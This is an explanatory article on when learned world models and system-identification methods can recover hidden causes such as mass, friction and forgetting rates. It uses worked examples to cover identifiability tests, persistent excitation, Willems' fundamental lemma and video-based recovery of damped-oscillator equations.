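# What learned world models can and cannot infer about hidden causes

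## What does it mean for a hidden cause to be recoverable?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations, or a compressed form of them, usually given the actions taken. Engineers build world models so that a robot or software agent can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions jointly.

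Much of what determines the next observation does not appear in any single observation. A photograph of a box shows its position but not its mass, and a photograph of a car at a junction does not show where the driver means to go. A model can infer such causes only from their effects over time, and sometimes it cannot infer them however much data it has. Control theorists and statisticians learned to tell recoverable causes from unrecoverable ones decades before current world models. Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström's article "On structural identifiability" dates from 1970, and *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) still cites it.

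### States, parameters and windows

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) starts from a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent acts, the environment's state changes in a way that depends on the action, and the agent partially observes the result. The latent state is the set of changing variables behind the observations, such as the speed of a box that a camera records one frame at a time.

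Many world models compute a stand-in for the latent state. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes a design in which an encoder turns past observations and actions into a vector, and a second function predicts the next vector from the current one and the chosen action. Researchers also call this learned vector a latent state, but it need not correspond to the real one.

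A hidden parameter also affects what happens without showing in any single observation, but it stays fixed for a whole episode, or one continuous run of a task. Mass is the usual example. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) formalized the idea for reinforcement learning by describing a family of tasks that share one law of motion but differ in a vector of unknown numbers, which stays constant during each task. Even an agent that observes the full physical state at every moment can benefit from remembering the past because, as Zhu points out, past transitions help identify the dynamics. The model infers the hidden parameter from an observation window, which is a finite stretch of observations and actions.

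### A block on an oiled table

Suppose a block of mass m slides on a film of oil, which resists it with a force proportional to its speed. Write v for the speed, v′ for the acceleration, c for the friction coefficient and F for the force of any push. Newton's second law gives

m v′ = F − c v

A camera records the block's position at every instant, without error, for as long as anyone likes. Can it recover m and c?

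If nobody pushes, F is zero and the equation becomes v′ = −(c/m) v. The speed decays as e^(−(c/m)t), so it depends on mass and friction only through their ratio. The speeds of a light block with m = 1 and c = 0.5 and a heavy block with m = 2 and c = 1 both decay at a rate of 0.5 per second. Both blocks keep about 37% of their speed after two seconds and about 14% after four, and if they start at the same speed, their motion will always look identical.

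Now someone pushes each block from rest with a force of 2 newtons. The light block initially accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the heavy one at 1. Later they approach top speeds of 4 and 2 metres per second, respectively. An observer who knows the force can therefore tell the blocks apart, which was impossible from watching them coast, however long they were watched.

The force must be known. A push of 2 newtons on the light block and a push of 4 newtons on the heavy one produce exactly the same film, so an observer who has no measurement of the force can't tell the blocks apart. More footage or a sharper camera would not help, because multiplying m, c and F by any common factor leaves the motion unchanged.

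*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) studies world models in nearly this setting, a simulated arena called PokeWorld in which a finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness never affect how a frame looks. PokeWorld's drag parameter is the rate at which velocity decays, the equivalent of c/m, so a glide determines the drag whatever the object's mass. The mass can be inferred from how much a contact impulse changes the object's velocity. A model can therefore recover friction from a glide if "friction" means c/m, but not if it means c.

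### The definitions

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything that could be observed in the given setting. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, group all possible parameter values into observationally equivalent classes and count a quantity as identified if it is constant within each class. For the coasting block, each class contains all the pairs (m, c) with the same ratio, so the ratio is identified but the mass is not.

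A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data from the given kind of experiment determine it uniquely. This means that if two parameter vectors θ and θ* produce the same output y(t) at all times, the parameter must have the same value in both. Checking this takes no data. *On Finding and Using Identifiable Parameter Combinations* lists the requirements as the model's equations, its initial conditions, and the places where inputs enter and outputs leave. Identifiability depends on the experiment, so the block's mass can be unidentifiable from coasting but identifiable from a known push.

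A parameter is globally identifiable if only one value fits the observations, and locally identifiable if no nearby value also fits, though distant ones may. For example, suppose two coasting blocks start at the same speed, their speeds decay at rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and an observer records only the sum of the speeds. Any small change to either rate would alter the recording, but swapping the rates would not, so the observer can learn both rates but not which block has which. *Structural Identifiability of Dynamic Systems Biology Models* (Villaverde, Barreiro and Papachristodoulou, 2016) gives a classic example in which a sensor reports only the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle is only locally identifiable, because nearby angles give different readings but angles a full turn apart give the same one.

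Practical identifiability is the stricter requirement that the finite, noisy data at hand determine the quantity with useful precision. Pushing each of the two blocks with 2 newtons for a hundredth of a second brings them to about 0.02 and 0.01 metres per second. That difference is enough to tell them apart in principle, but not with a camera that has an error of 0.05 metres per second. A longer observation window or a better instrument helps in this case. Villaverde and colleagues warn against confusing structural and practical problems, because an experimenter who mistakes a structural problem for a practical one will keep running new experiments that cannot solve it.

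The profile likelihood, which Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) recommend in *On structural and practical identifiability*, can show whether a parameter is structurally or only practically unidentifiable. It involves holding one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the misfit. For the coasting block, fixing m at 1, 2 and 10 moves the best c to 0.5, 1 and 5, and the fit never changes, so the plot is a flat line. A parameter that is only practically unidentifiable gives a curve with a minimum, but one too shallow on at least one side to bound the estimate.

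When a quantity is not identifiable, the data and assumptions only narrow it to an identified set, which contains every explanation consistent with them. For a block that coasts at decay rate 0.5, the set is the line c = 0.5m. If the observer also knows that the mass is between 1 and 3 kilograms, the set shrinks to the segment of that line with c between 0.5 and 1.5, which may be enough for some purposes.

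### Two tests on paper

One test is to look for a transformation of the parameters, and sometimes the hidden states, that leaves every output unchanged. For the coasting block, multiplying m and c by the same factor is such a symmetry. Applying a known force F breaks the symmetry, because doubling m and c without changing F halves the acceleration from rest. In *Framing structural identifiability in terms of parameter symmetries*, Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2024) proved that a combination of parameters is locally identifiable if and only if every such symmetry leaves it unchanged. Their follow-up, *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026), extends the result to hidden states.

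Finding one symmetry proves that something is unidentifiable, but failing to find one proves little unless the search covered every kind of symmetry. *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* (Villaverde and Massonis, 2021) shows that a published shortcut can fail because it looks only for rescalings. The shortcut classifies a standard model of a firing neuron as identifiable, even though shifting one hidden state and two parameters by matched amounts leaves the output unchanged.

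The same thing can happen with the block. Suppose the table has a slight unknown tilt, which adds a constant force w, and the observer's speedometer has an unknown constant offset b. Under a known push that goes on and off, any rescaling would change the readings. But if the true speed is lower by some amount ε, the offset is higher by ε, and w is lower by cε, every reading stays the same.

The other test eliminates the hidden states by rewriting the model as an equation that contains only measured quantities and parameters. The coefficients of that equation show which combinations of parameters can be recovered. Borgqvist and colleagues give the example of two chemicals that form at rates κ₁ and κ₂ and decay at the same rate λ, with an instrument that measures only their total, y. Adding the two chemicals' equations gives y′ + λy − (κ₁ + κ₂) = 0. The decay rate appears on its own, but the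 formation rates appear only as a sum, so no measurement of the total can separate them.

For the filmed block, the camera measures the position x and the speed is hidden. Replacing v by x′ and dividing by m gives these results:

| Push | Equation in the recorded position | What perfect data fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | x″ + (c/m) x′ = 0 | c/m |
| Constant, force known | x″ + (c/m) x′ − F/m = 0 | c/m and F/m, hence both m and c |
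| Constant, force unknown | x″ + (c/m) x′ − F/m = 0 | c/m and F/m only |

The last row has only two numbers from which to determine three unknowns. Elimination also shows that w and b cannot be recovered separately for the tilted table, because they appear only in the combination w + cb.

### A parameter as a state that never changes

Control theory has a related notion called observability. A system is observable if its outputs over a finite time determine its internal state. Rudolf Kalman formulated observability for linear systems, and Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener extended it to nonlinear ones. Identifiability is a special case, because we can treat the parameters m and c as two extra states that obey m′ = 0 and c′ = 0. Finding the parameters is then part of finding the state.

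This gives a mechanical test, which Villaverde and colleagues automated. The test uses a matrix whose entries measure how the output and its successive time derivatives respond to a small change in each unknown. If the rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows) equals the number of unknowns, the system is locally observable and identifiable.

Suppose the instrument measures the block's speed, and the unknowns are v, m and c. During coasting, the output and its first two derivatives are v, −(c/m)v and (c/m)²v. The matrix has rank 2 instead of 3, because scaling m and c by the same factor doesn't change the output. With a known constant push F, the determinant of the matrix is F(F − cv)/m⁴. It is zero when F is zero, which is the coasting case, and also when v = F/c, which is the block's top speed, where friction balances the push. A steady known push on a block already at that speed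 reveals c but not m. Control theorists use the term persistent excitation for the requirement that inputs vary enough to avoid such failures.

*Full observability and estimation of unknown inputs, states and parameters* develops an approach that includes an unknown force in the same matrix as one more unknown. For the block, the resulting matrix does not detect changes that scale m, c and F by the same factor.

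Ordinary engineering models often have states and parameters that cannot be recovered from the available measurements. The software documentation page *Identifiability* analyses a textbook system of four connected water tanks with sensors on two of them. Only three of the 15 states and parameters can be recovered: the two measured levels and the parameter that sets how the pumped water divides between tanks. According to the page, an optimiser will still generally find parameters that predict the system well, but they may not be the correct ones.

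### Good predictions, wrong causes

World models are trained to predict, so training does not penalize them for confusing two explanations that are equivalent in the setting that produced the data. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) reports that a gradient-based method, using only a robot's slow pushes, recovered the product of an object's mass and friction well enough to predict how it would move and turn, but its separate values for mass and friction could be far from the truth. Such an error shows up when the setting changes. A model that has mistaken the light block for the heavy one predicts every glide perfectly, but its prediction for a known push is off by a factor of two.

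An experiment can separate equivalent explanations if they predict different results for it. In *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics* (2020), a known force F pushes a block of unknown mass m against dry friction, which, unlike drag from oil, does not depend on speed. The block's acceleration is F/m − μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration. This single constant is not enough to determine both m and μ. The experimenters therefore let the block run into a second block of known mass and the same material, after which the two moved together. This gave them the second equation they needed to find both unknowns.

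*LLM-IDEA* (2026) applies the principle to testing automated scientists by varying whether a hidden property can be recovered. The property, such as a charge, enters the law only as a product with another property. If the agents see only one configuration, the product is a single constant and they cannot determine its factors. If they see a family of systems with different factors, the product varies in a pattern that no single constant can fit.

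### What a Bayesian learner does with the rest

A Bayesian learner starts with prior probabilities and updates them on data. For two rival explanations, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's probability under one explanation to its probability under the other (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025, *The Bayesian Way*). If the explanations are observationally equivalent, any possible data set is equally probable under both, so the Bayes factor is always 1 and data never change the odds between them.

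A learner can become more confident about a block's mass m even when the film shows only the ratio c/m. Suppose it starts with three hypotheses about a coasting block: 40% on (m = 1, c = 0.5), 10% on (m = 2, c = 1) and 50% on (m = 2, c = 0.5). The film shows a decay rate c/m of 0.5, which rules out the third hypothesis and raises the probability that m = 1 from 40% to 80%. The other two hypotheses both predict that rate, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. A learner that started with those two probabilities swapped would now be 80% sure that m = 2.

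Florens and Simoni state the general rule that, once the identified quantity is fixed, the posterior for the rest equals the prior for the rest. The overall probabilities for the rest may still shift if the prior linked them to the identified quantity. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described the drawback of such an analysis as the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), unlimited data locate the identified region, and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it. An informative prior can also make nonidentifiability hard to notice, since it can produce a peaked posterior from a flat likelihood. Wieland and colleagues would use such a prior only where it rests on real knowledge of the system.

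A neural network usually has no explicit prior, but its training data can act as one. *Nudge Before You Push* (2026) trains a model to estimate an object's mass by nudging it, in a simulator that draws friction from a fixed range. Resistance to a slow push depends on friction times weight. The trained model had an average error of 0.652 kilograms, compared with 0.639 for an ideal Bayesian estimator given only the exact resistance and the distributions from which the simulator draws mass and friction. The model also had access to motion and the first moments of contact, so the similar errors do not prove that it relied on resistance alone. But its errors correlated with friction (0.35) after controlling for mass, as one would expect if it used typical friction in place of friction it could not measure. On a floor more slippery than any in the simulator, an estimate made this way would be wrong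 and would give no indication of uncertainty.

A model's architecture can also determine what the data leave undetermined. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) finds that fully unconstrained models cannot infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone, but that building in some general physical structure, such as a separate channel for energy loss, makes the remaining laws identifiable. *PHAST* (2026) recovers accurate masses for a simulated mechanical system when the form of the system's potential energy is fixed to the correct one. These are real recoveries, but they depend on the built-in assumptions being right. A network with c fixed at 1 would infer from the light block's glide a mass of 2 kilograms, twice the true value, and would still predict the glide perfectly.

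## How varied must the inputs be?

A steady push could not reveal the mass of a block already at its top speed, because the input did not vary. For linear systems, control theory has an exact condition on how much an input must vary, which implies a minimum number of samples.

### A constant input

Take a system with one input u and one output y, observed at discrete steps:

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t)

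The coefficient a determines how much of the current output carries over to the next step, and b determines the effect of the input. If an operator holds the input u at 1 and the output has settled at 2, every step gives the same equation, 2a + b = 2. Both (a = 0.5, b = 1) and (a = 0.75, b = 0.5) satisfy it, and recording more steps would only repeat the equation, so it would not help distinguish between them.

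If the operator switches the input to 0, the first pair predicts an output of 1 at the next step and the second predicts 1.5. Observing that output gives a second equation, y = 2a, and the two equations determine both coefficients.

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, treat the simplest case, in which the output is y = φθ, where φ is a known number and θ is a single unknown. They proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, that one observation identifies θ if and only if φ is not zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so when φ = 0 the estimate y/φ is 0 whatever the true θ, even though the data contain no information about θ.

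With two unknowns, the pairs (y, u) must point in at least two directions, so non-zero data alone isn't enough. During the constant stretch every pair is (2, 1), and the switch adds (2, 0), which points in a second direction.

### The Hankel rank test

An experimenter can check whether an input varies enough before applying it. The test cuts the planned input sequence into overlapping windows of K steps and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix, called a Hankel matrix. For K = 2, the constant input 1, 1, 1, 1 gives three identical columns, while the input 1, 1, 0 gives two different ones:

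| Input | First row | Second row | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |

An input is persistently exciting of order K if the Hankel matrix of its length-K windows has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) describes this as the absence of any non-trivial linear relation of order K among the inputs. A constant input obeys the relation u(t+1) − u(t) = 0, so its order can't exceed 1.

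A sine wave has order 2, because a fixed linear rule gives each value from the previous two. Yang and Lee (2026) write in *A note on input signal generators* that engineers typically obtain an even order K by adding K/2 sine waves of different frequencies, and an odd order by also adding a constant. They also prove that a sequence of independent, uniformly distributed random numbers has, with probability 1, the highest order its length allows.

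That highest order follows from counting. If the input has m channels, such as the m motors of a robot arm, each window holds mK numbers, so the matrix has mK rows. A sequence of T samples contains T − K + 1 windows, which are the columns. Full row rank requires at least as many columns as rows, and so

T ≥ (m + 1)K − 1

### The fundamental lemma

Willems and colleagues used this condition to prove a result that control theorists now call the fundamental lemma. It applies to controllable linear systems whose law does not change over time. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer its state from any value to any other. If the system has n state variables and the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then every trajectory of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of the length-L windows in the recording. One recording is therefore enough to compute the response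 to any other input over L steps.

Suppose the system has one input channel and two state variables, and we want to recover all trajectories of length 10. The input must have order 2 + 10 = 12, which requires at least 2 × 12 − 1 = 23 samples. A recording of 23 samples contains 14 windows of length 10. Ten inputs and two numbers for the starting state determine a trajectory, so the possible trajectories form a 12-dimensional space, which the 14 windows must span.

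Willems and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that the order must exceed the length of the windows. The extra two orders are needed because of the state. Suppose the recording obeyed a linear relation between the state and the next ten inputs, so that the windows missed a direction. Van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, use the system's law to rewrite such a relation at successive steps, then combine the versions so that the state cancels, leaving a relation among 12 consecutive inputs. Excitation of order 12 forces every coefficient in this new relation to be zero, and controllability then forces the original relation to be trivial as well.

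The lemma does not guarantee that the physical state variables can be recovered, because input and output data identify the system only up to a change of internal coordinates. A learned state vector could be a rotated or stretched version of the physical one and predict just as well.

### Can an experimenter manage with less?

An experimenter who knows only the system's size cannot safely use a weaker input. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that an input must be persistently exciting of order n + L to work for every controllable system and every starting state. For any input that does not meet this condition, they construct a controllable system and a starting state for which it fails.

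A particular system may need much less. Shakouri and colleagues describe a system with two state variables that outputs each input two steps later. For windows of length 1, the lemma requires order 3 and hence at least five samples, but the three inputs 1, 0, 0 are enough for this system from any starting state.

Yang and Lee show that this luck is typical for systems with one input and one output. In the example with two state variables and windows of length 10, an input of order below 10 always fails. An input of order 10 or 11 fails for some starting states, but Yang and Lee prove that for almost all systems these states form a set of measure zero, so a starting state drawn at random would avoid them. Five sine waves and 21 samples would then be enough, rather than six sine waves and 23 samples. A starting state close to one of the exceptions would presumably still give poorly conditioned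 data, which matters when there is noise.

Choosing each input based on earlier results reduces the number of samples further. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (2021) describes a method for experiments in which the state is measurable and proves that it needs exactly n + m samples, whereas a persistently exciting input of order n + 1 needs at least nm + n + m. With ten state variables and two inputs, the method needs 12 samples rather than at least 32. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (2024) also finds that fewer samples are needed than the lemma requires, in this case for input and output data. These methods choose inputs that reveal something new. Inputs that follow the state by a fixed rule can make the data less informative. If u(t) = −y(t) in the first example, the data reveal only a − b.

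Several short recordings can replace a long one. Van Waarde and colleagues place the Hankel matrices of all the recordings side by side and require the combined matrix to have full row rank. The recordings can meet this condition together even if none meets it alone. For order 12 and one input channel, twelve recordings of 12 samples each could suffice, since each contributes one column. In one demonstration, van Waarde and colleagues split a 20-sample record with missing values at the gaps into pieces of 5, 6 and 6 samples, and showed that the pieces were jointly exciting enough to identify a system with two state variables.

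This result is encouraging for world models, which often learn from many separate episodes, but it assumes that the same system produced every recording. If each episode has a new object with a new mass, pooling the episodes can reveal the general law of motion, but the current object's mass can be inferred only from the current observation window. The inputs within that window must therefore vary enough to reveal the mass.

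### What one experiment leaves open

Many systems are not controllable, so the fundamental lemma doesn't apply to them. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) extends the lemma by relaxing both the controllability and persistent excitation requirements, and the extension can be used for predictive control, among other uses. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) instead work out which of the system's coefficients an experiment determines.

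They consider linear systems of the form x′ = Ax + Bu and assume that the experimenter measures the whole state x exactly. The n × n matrix A describes how the state variables affect one another's rates of change, and B describes the effect of the inputs. An experiment consists of a starting state and an input. One of their examples has three state variables and two inputs:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + u₁

x₂′ = 2x₂ + x₃ + 2u₁ + u₂

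x₃′ = 3x₃

Neither the inputs nor the other variables affect x₃. If x₃ starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the experimenter does.

The visible subspace is the set of directions that the experiment can reach. It consists of all linear combinations of the starting state, the columns of B, and the vectors produced by multiplying these by A up to n − 1 times. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push, and multiplying by A shows where the dynamics carry each vector. The state never leaves this subspace. In the example, the visible subspace from the starting state (1, −1, 0) is the plane x₃ = 0, so its dimension k is 2. From (0, 0, 1), it is the whole three-dimensional space.

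The identified set contains every pair (A, B) that would have produced the observed trajectory. Ulusarslan and colleagues proved that, if the trajectory is informative enough, all the pairs in this set have the same B and the same dynamics inside the visible subspace. Persistent excitation of order k + 1 guarantees such a trajectory. Outside the visible subspace, A can be anything. Each of the n − k missing directions has n coefficients, so n(n − k) coefficients remain free.

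In the example, that makes 3 × (3 − 2) = 3 free numbers, which are the effects of x₃ on the three rates of change. Their true values are 0, 1 and 3. Ulusarslan and colleagues replace them with 0, 0 and 4. If both systems start at (1, −1, 0), no input can distinguish them. If they start at (0, 0, 1), after one unit of time x₃ has grown to about 20 in the true system and about 55 in the other.

The reason for the theorem is the same as in the example with a constant input. If two systems produce the same trajectory, their rates of change agree at every moment. Writing ΔA and ΔB for the differences between their matrices, this means that

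ΔA x(t) + ΔB u(t) = 0

at all times. If the states and inputs together vary in every visible direction, this forces ΔB to be zero and ΔA to be zero on the visible subspace. With the constant input, the two candidate systems differed by 0.25 in a and −0.5 in b, and 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 is zero, so the data could not expose the difference.

One informative experiment narrows the identified set as far as running every possible input from the same starting state would. To learn more, the experimenter has to start from a different state. The identified set after several experiments is the intersection of the individual sets. Suppose a system has ten state variables and the first experiment has a visible subspace of dimension 5, which leaves 50 free numbers. If a second experiment adds three new directions to that subspace, 20 free numbers remain. Similarly, varying an agent's environment can narrow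 the set of goals that explain its behaviour.

The third variable in the example also shows that an experiment can identify an entire system even if the system is not controllable. No input can move x₃ away from zero, but an experiment that starts with x₃ = 1 can reveal its effects.

### Tests on simulated systems

Ulusarslan and colleagues generated random systems in which many coefficients were zero and found that controllability became much rarer as the proportion of zeros rose. Whether an experiment could identify one of these systems depended heavily on the starting state. When they kept each entry of the starting state with probability 0.25 and set the rest to zero, 27% of the combinations of system and starting state were fully identifiable. The share rose to 52% at a probability of 0.5, 76% at 0.75 and 100% when they kept every entry.

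They also tested whether standard methods recover the part of a system that is recoverable according to the theorem. They simulated 270 combinations of system and starting state, each with ten state variables and a visible subspace of between 5 and 10 dimensions, and recorded 80 steps under a sufficiently varied input. Without noise, three methods based on least squares recovered the visible dynamics almost exactly, but the methods' error on the full system stayed well above zero whenever part of it was invisible. They then tested one of these methods on systems with up to 100 state variables, keeping the visible dimension at 5. The relative error on the full system closely followed the invisible share of the dimensions, which reaches 95% in the largest systems.

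The fourth method learned the coefficients by gradient descent. It did worse on both measures, and its error on the visible dynamics did not vanish even without noise. It also failed to reproduce the training trajectories perfectly, and Ulusarslan and colleagues suspect the optimization was the cause. The theorem describes what a perfect fit would determine, but training may not reach one. This is a reason for caution in applying such results to world models, which also learn by gradient descent and usually have to represent nonlinear dynamics.

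### Designed practice and passive records

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, show what a lack of variation can do to a nonlinear model with hidden parameters. Their model describes how students learn and forget. For a single topic, with M for mastery on a scale from 0 to 1 and p for the intensity of practice, it reads

M′ = r(1 − e^(−αp))(1 − M) − λM

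Here λ is the forgetting rate, r is the maximum benefit from practice, and α determines how quickly that benefit levels off as practice intensifies. In the full model, practice on one topic can also help with another.

Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, with two topics, an observer who can track mastery continuously and without noise can determine every parameter if the student follows a suitable practice schedule. The schedule needs a period of rest and, for each topic, a period in which the student practises only that topic at varying intensity.

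During rest, the equation reduces to M′ = −λM, so the decay gives the forgetting rate λ. If mastery falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in ten days, λ is about 0.069 per day. Once λ is known, the observer can work out the benefit term r(1 − e^(−αp)) from how mastery changes during practice. If this term equals 0.2 at intensity 1, both r = 0.4 with α = 0.69 and r = 0.25 with α = 1.61 fit. Doubling the intensity distinguishes them, because the benefit rises to 0.3 in the first case and only to 0.24 in the second. Practising one topic at a time shows how much each topic helps the other.

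On simulated data with such a schedule, the formulas recovered the parameters of a two-topic model to machine precision. With five topics, where the theorem is only conjectured to hold, a trained model recovered exactly which topics helped which.

Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to the Junyi dataset, using the exercise records of 25,000 students on 39 topics. Nobody had designed these students' practice schedules. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, which might look like evidence that the model had found something real about forgetting. Further tests undermined that reading:

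| What they fitted | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rates, original records | Topic difficulty | 0.83 |
| Forgetting rates, each student's answers in random order | Topic difficulty | 0.83 |
| Error rate for known skills, in an older model without forgetting rates | Topic difficulty | 0.80 |
| Forgetting rates, using real elapsed time | Forgetting measured directly | 0.49 |
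| Forgetting rates, ignoring real elapsed time | Forgetting measured directly | 0.50 |

The correlation with difficulty remained even when the answers were in random order, which destroys any information about forgetting. Adding the real times between answers did not help the model find the forgetting that Kostanian and Beklaryan could measure directly. A model with one forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers as accurately as a model with 39 separate rates.

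The explanation resembles the example with a constant input. Under steady practice, mastery settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of the benefit term to the forgetting rate. A topic with many wrong answers can therefore get a high forgetting rate whether or not students forget it quickly. The records contain some forgetting, with accuracy falling from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4% of the answers came a day or more after the previous one, so they had little weight in the fit. Kostanian and Beklaryan also coded every exercise as practice of the same intensity, which by itself makes it impossible to separate r from α.

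Comparing simulated students with real ones doesn't show whether the schedule caused the failure or the model is wrong about real students. Kostanian and Beklaryan therefore kept the real schedules but replaced the answers with ones simulated from the model itself. When they gave every topic the same true forgetting rate, the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. When they gave the topics different rates unrelated to difficulty, the fitted rates correlated with the true ones at only 0.18. So the method fails on these schedules even when the model is exactly right, although this does not account for all of the 0.83 correlation found in the real records.

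A designed schedule does not guarantee that an observer can infer hidden causes from right and wrong answers alone. Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 students with rest periods and separate practice of 39 topics at two intensities. With the parameter values they originally planned, forgetting barely affected the answers, and the fitted rates were nearly unrelated to the true ones (a correlation of 0.11). They then chose values that made forgetting easier to observe, and the correlation rose to 0.40 after they controlled for difficulty. It fell to 0.03 when they shuffled the answers. Even with the new values, the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. They have not yet tried a designed schedule with real students.

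## How long must the observation last, and how precise must it be?

Varied inputs help little if the recording misses their effects. A film of the block on the oiled table may end before the push that would reveal its mass. It may also contain too few readings, since many pairs of mass and friction would explain a single reading of the speed during a known push. Or the camera's measurements may be too noisy to tell a light block from a heavy one. A missing push requires a different experiment, too few readings require more of them, and noise requires a better instrument or a recording long enough to average it out.

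### Windows without the revealing event

*Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose next state is a sum of known functions of the current state and input, each multiplied by an unknown weight, plus a random disturbance. If one of the functions is zero at every step of the recording, its weight has no effect on the recorded states and can't be inferred from them.

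Musavi and colleagues prove that random inputs avoid this problem if the system is suitably stable and all the functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Polynomials and sines are analytic, so the result covers simple models of pendulums and quadrotors. The result holds because an analytic function that is zero throughout a region must be zero everywhere.

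The contact force between a finger and an object is zero until they touch, so an observer learns nothing about the object's mass from a finger that moves at random and never reaches it. Similarly, an observer can't tell which of two plans an agent is following while both plans require the same steps.

### An unknown distortion of position

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, ask when a video alone reveals the equation behind a motion. They consider the damped oscillator,

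z″ + γ₁ z′ + γ₀ z = 0

Here z is the displacement from the rest position, γ₀ measures the pull back towards it, and γ₁ measures the damping. For a block of mass m on a spring of stiffness k with friction coefficient c, γ₀ is k/m and γ₁ is c/m, so even exact estimates of γ₀ and γ₁ would give only ratios of the physical constants.

A neural network turns each frame into a single number ẑ, without receiving the true displacement z. Training adjusts the network and two coefficients, η₁ and η₀, until ẑ″ + η₁ẑ′ + η₀ẑ is as close to zero as possible. A penalty stops the network from giving every frame the number zero, which would make this expression zero with any coefficients. Wang and colleagues assume that ẑ = f(z) for some smooth function f, meaning that the network may stretch or bend the scale of displacement, but its output depends on nothing else in the frame.

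A network can fit the equation perfectly with the wrong coefficients. Suppose γ₀ and γ₁ are both 4 and the displacement is e^(−2t). A network that outputs the square of the displacement, e^(−4t), satisfies the equation perfectly with η₀ = 16 and η₁ = 8. If the object moves in one direction throughout the clip, any choice of coefficients will fit under some distortion f.

### Why three velocities are enough

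The ambiguity disappears if the object passes through every position in some range with at least three different velocities. Wang and colleagues call this condition level-set slope coverage. Direction counts, so passing a point leftwards and rightwards at the same speed gives two velocities.

To see why this works, substitute ẑ = f(z) into the learned equation. By the chain rule, ẑ′ = f′(z) z′ and ẑ″ = f″(z)(z′)² + f′(z) z″. The true equation gives z″ = −γ₁z′ − γ₀z. Writing u for a position and v for the velocity at which the object passes it, the learned equation becomes

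f″(u) v² + (η₁ − γ₁) f′(u) v + [η₀ f(u) − γ₀ u f′(u)] = 0

For a fixed position u, this is a quadratic in v. A quadratic has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero. If the object passes u at three different velocities, the quadratic has three roots, so every coefficient must be zero.

The first coefficient gives f″(u) = 0 across a whole range of positions, so f(u) = au + b on that range. The slope a is nonzero because the theorem assumes that the network's output varies with position, so the second coefficient gives η₁ = γ₁. Substituting the formula for f into the third gives η₀ = γ₀. The network has recovered the displacement up to a change of units, which does not affect the coefficients.

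### One clip or three

An underdamped system, with γ₁² < 4γ₀, swings back and forth, less far each time. It passes a position near the centre moving right, then left, then right again more slowly, so it has three different velocities at that position. Wang and colleagues prove that a clip lasting two full periods has coverage wherever in the swing it begins.

Observing for two periods is a safe rule, but shorter observations can be enough. For a simulated pendulum with a period of π seconds, two periods last 2π seconds, or about 6.3. Coverage began at 1.1π seconds, or about 3.5, and the estimates became accurate at about the same length.

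Critically damped and overdamped systems return to rest without repeated swings. They pass any position at most twice, so no single clip has coverage, however long it lasts. This shows only that the theorem's sufficient condition fails, but if the object moves in one direction throughout the clip, the distortion argument above shows that the ambiguity is real. Consistent with this, simulations of a critically damped pendulum with a true γ₀ of 4 gave single-clip estimates of 8.3 after one second, 2.5 after two and 1.4 after three. Over the same lengths, the spread between five training runs fell from 0.33 to 0.04, even though the estimates remained wrong.

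Three clips can replace the three passes. If three motions obey the same equation, the network applies the same f to all of them, and they pass a shared range of positions at three different velocities, then the same proof works. The table gives results for simulated pendulums with the same starting distance from the centre:

| Motion | True γ₀ and γ₁ | Clips | Coverage | Estimated γ₀ and γ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
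| Underdamped | 4.0016 and 0.08 | One, 0.5π seconds | No | 5.06 and −0.97 |
| Underdamped | 4.0016 and 0.08 | One, 2.5π seconds | Yes | 4.00 and 0.08 |
| Critically damped | 4 and 4 | Three | No | 2.35 and 2.76 |
| Critically damped | 4 and 4 | Three | Yes | 4.02 and 4.04 |
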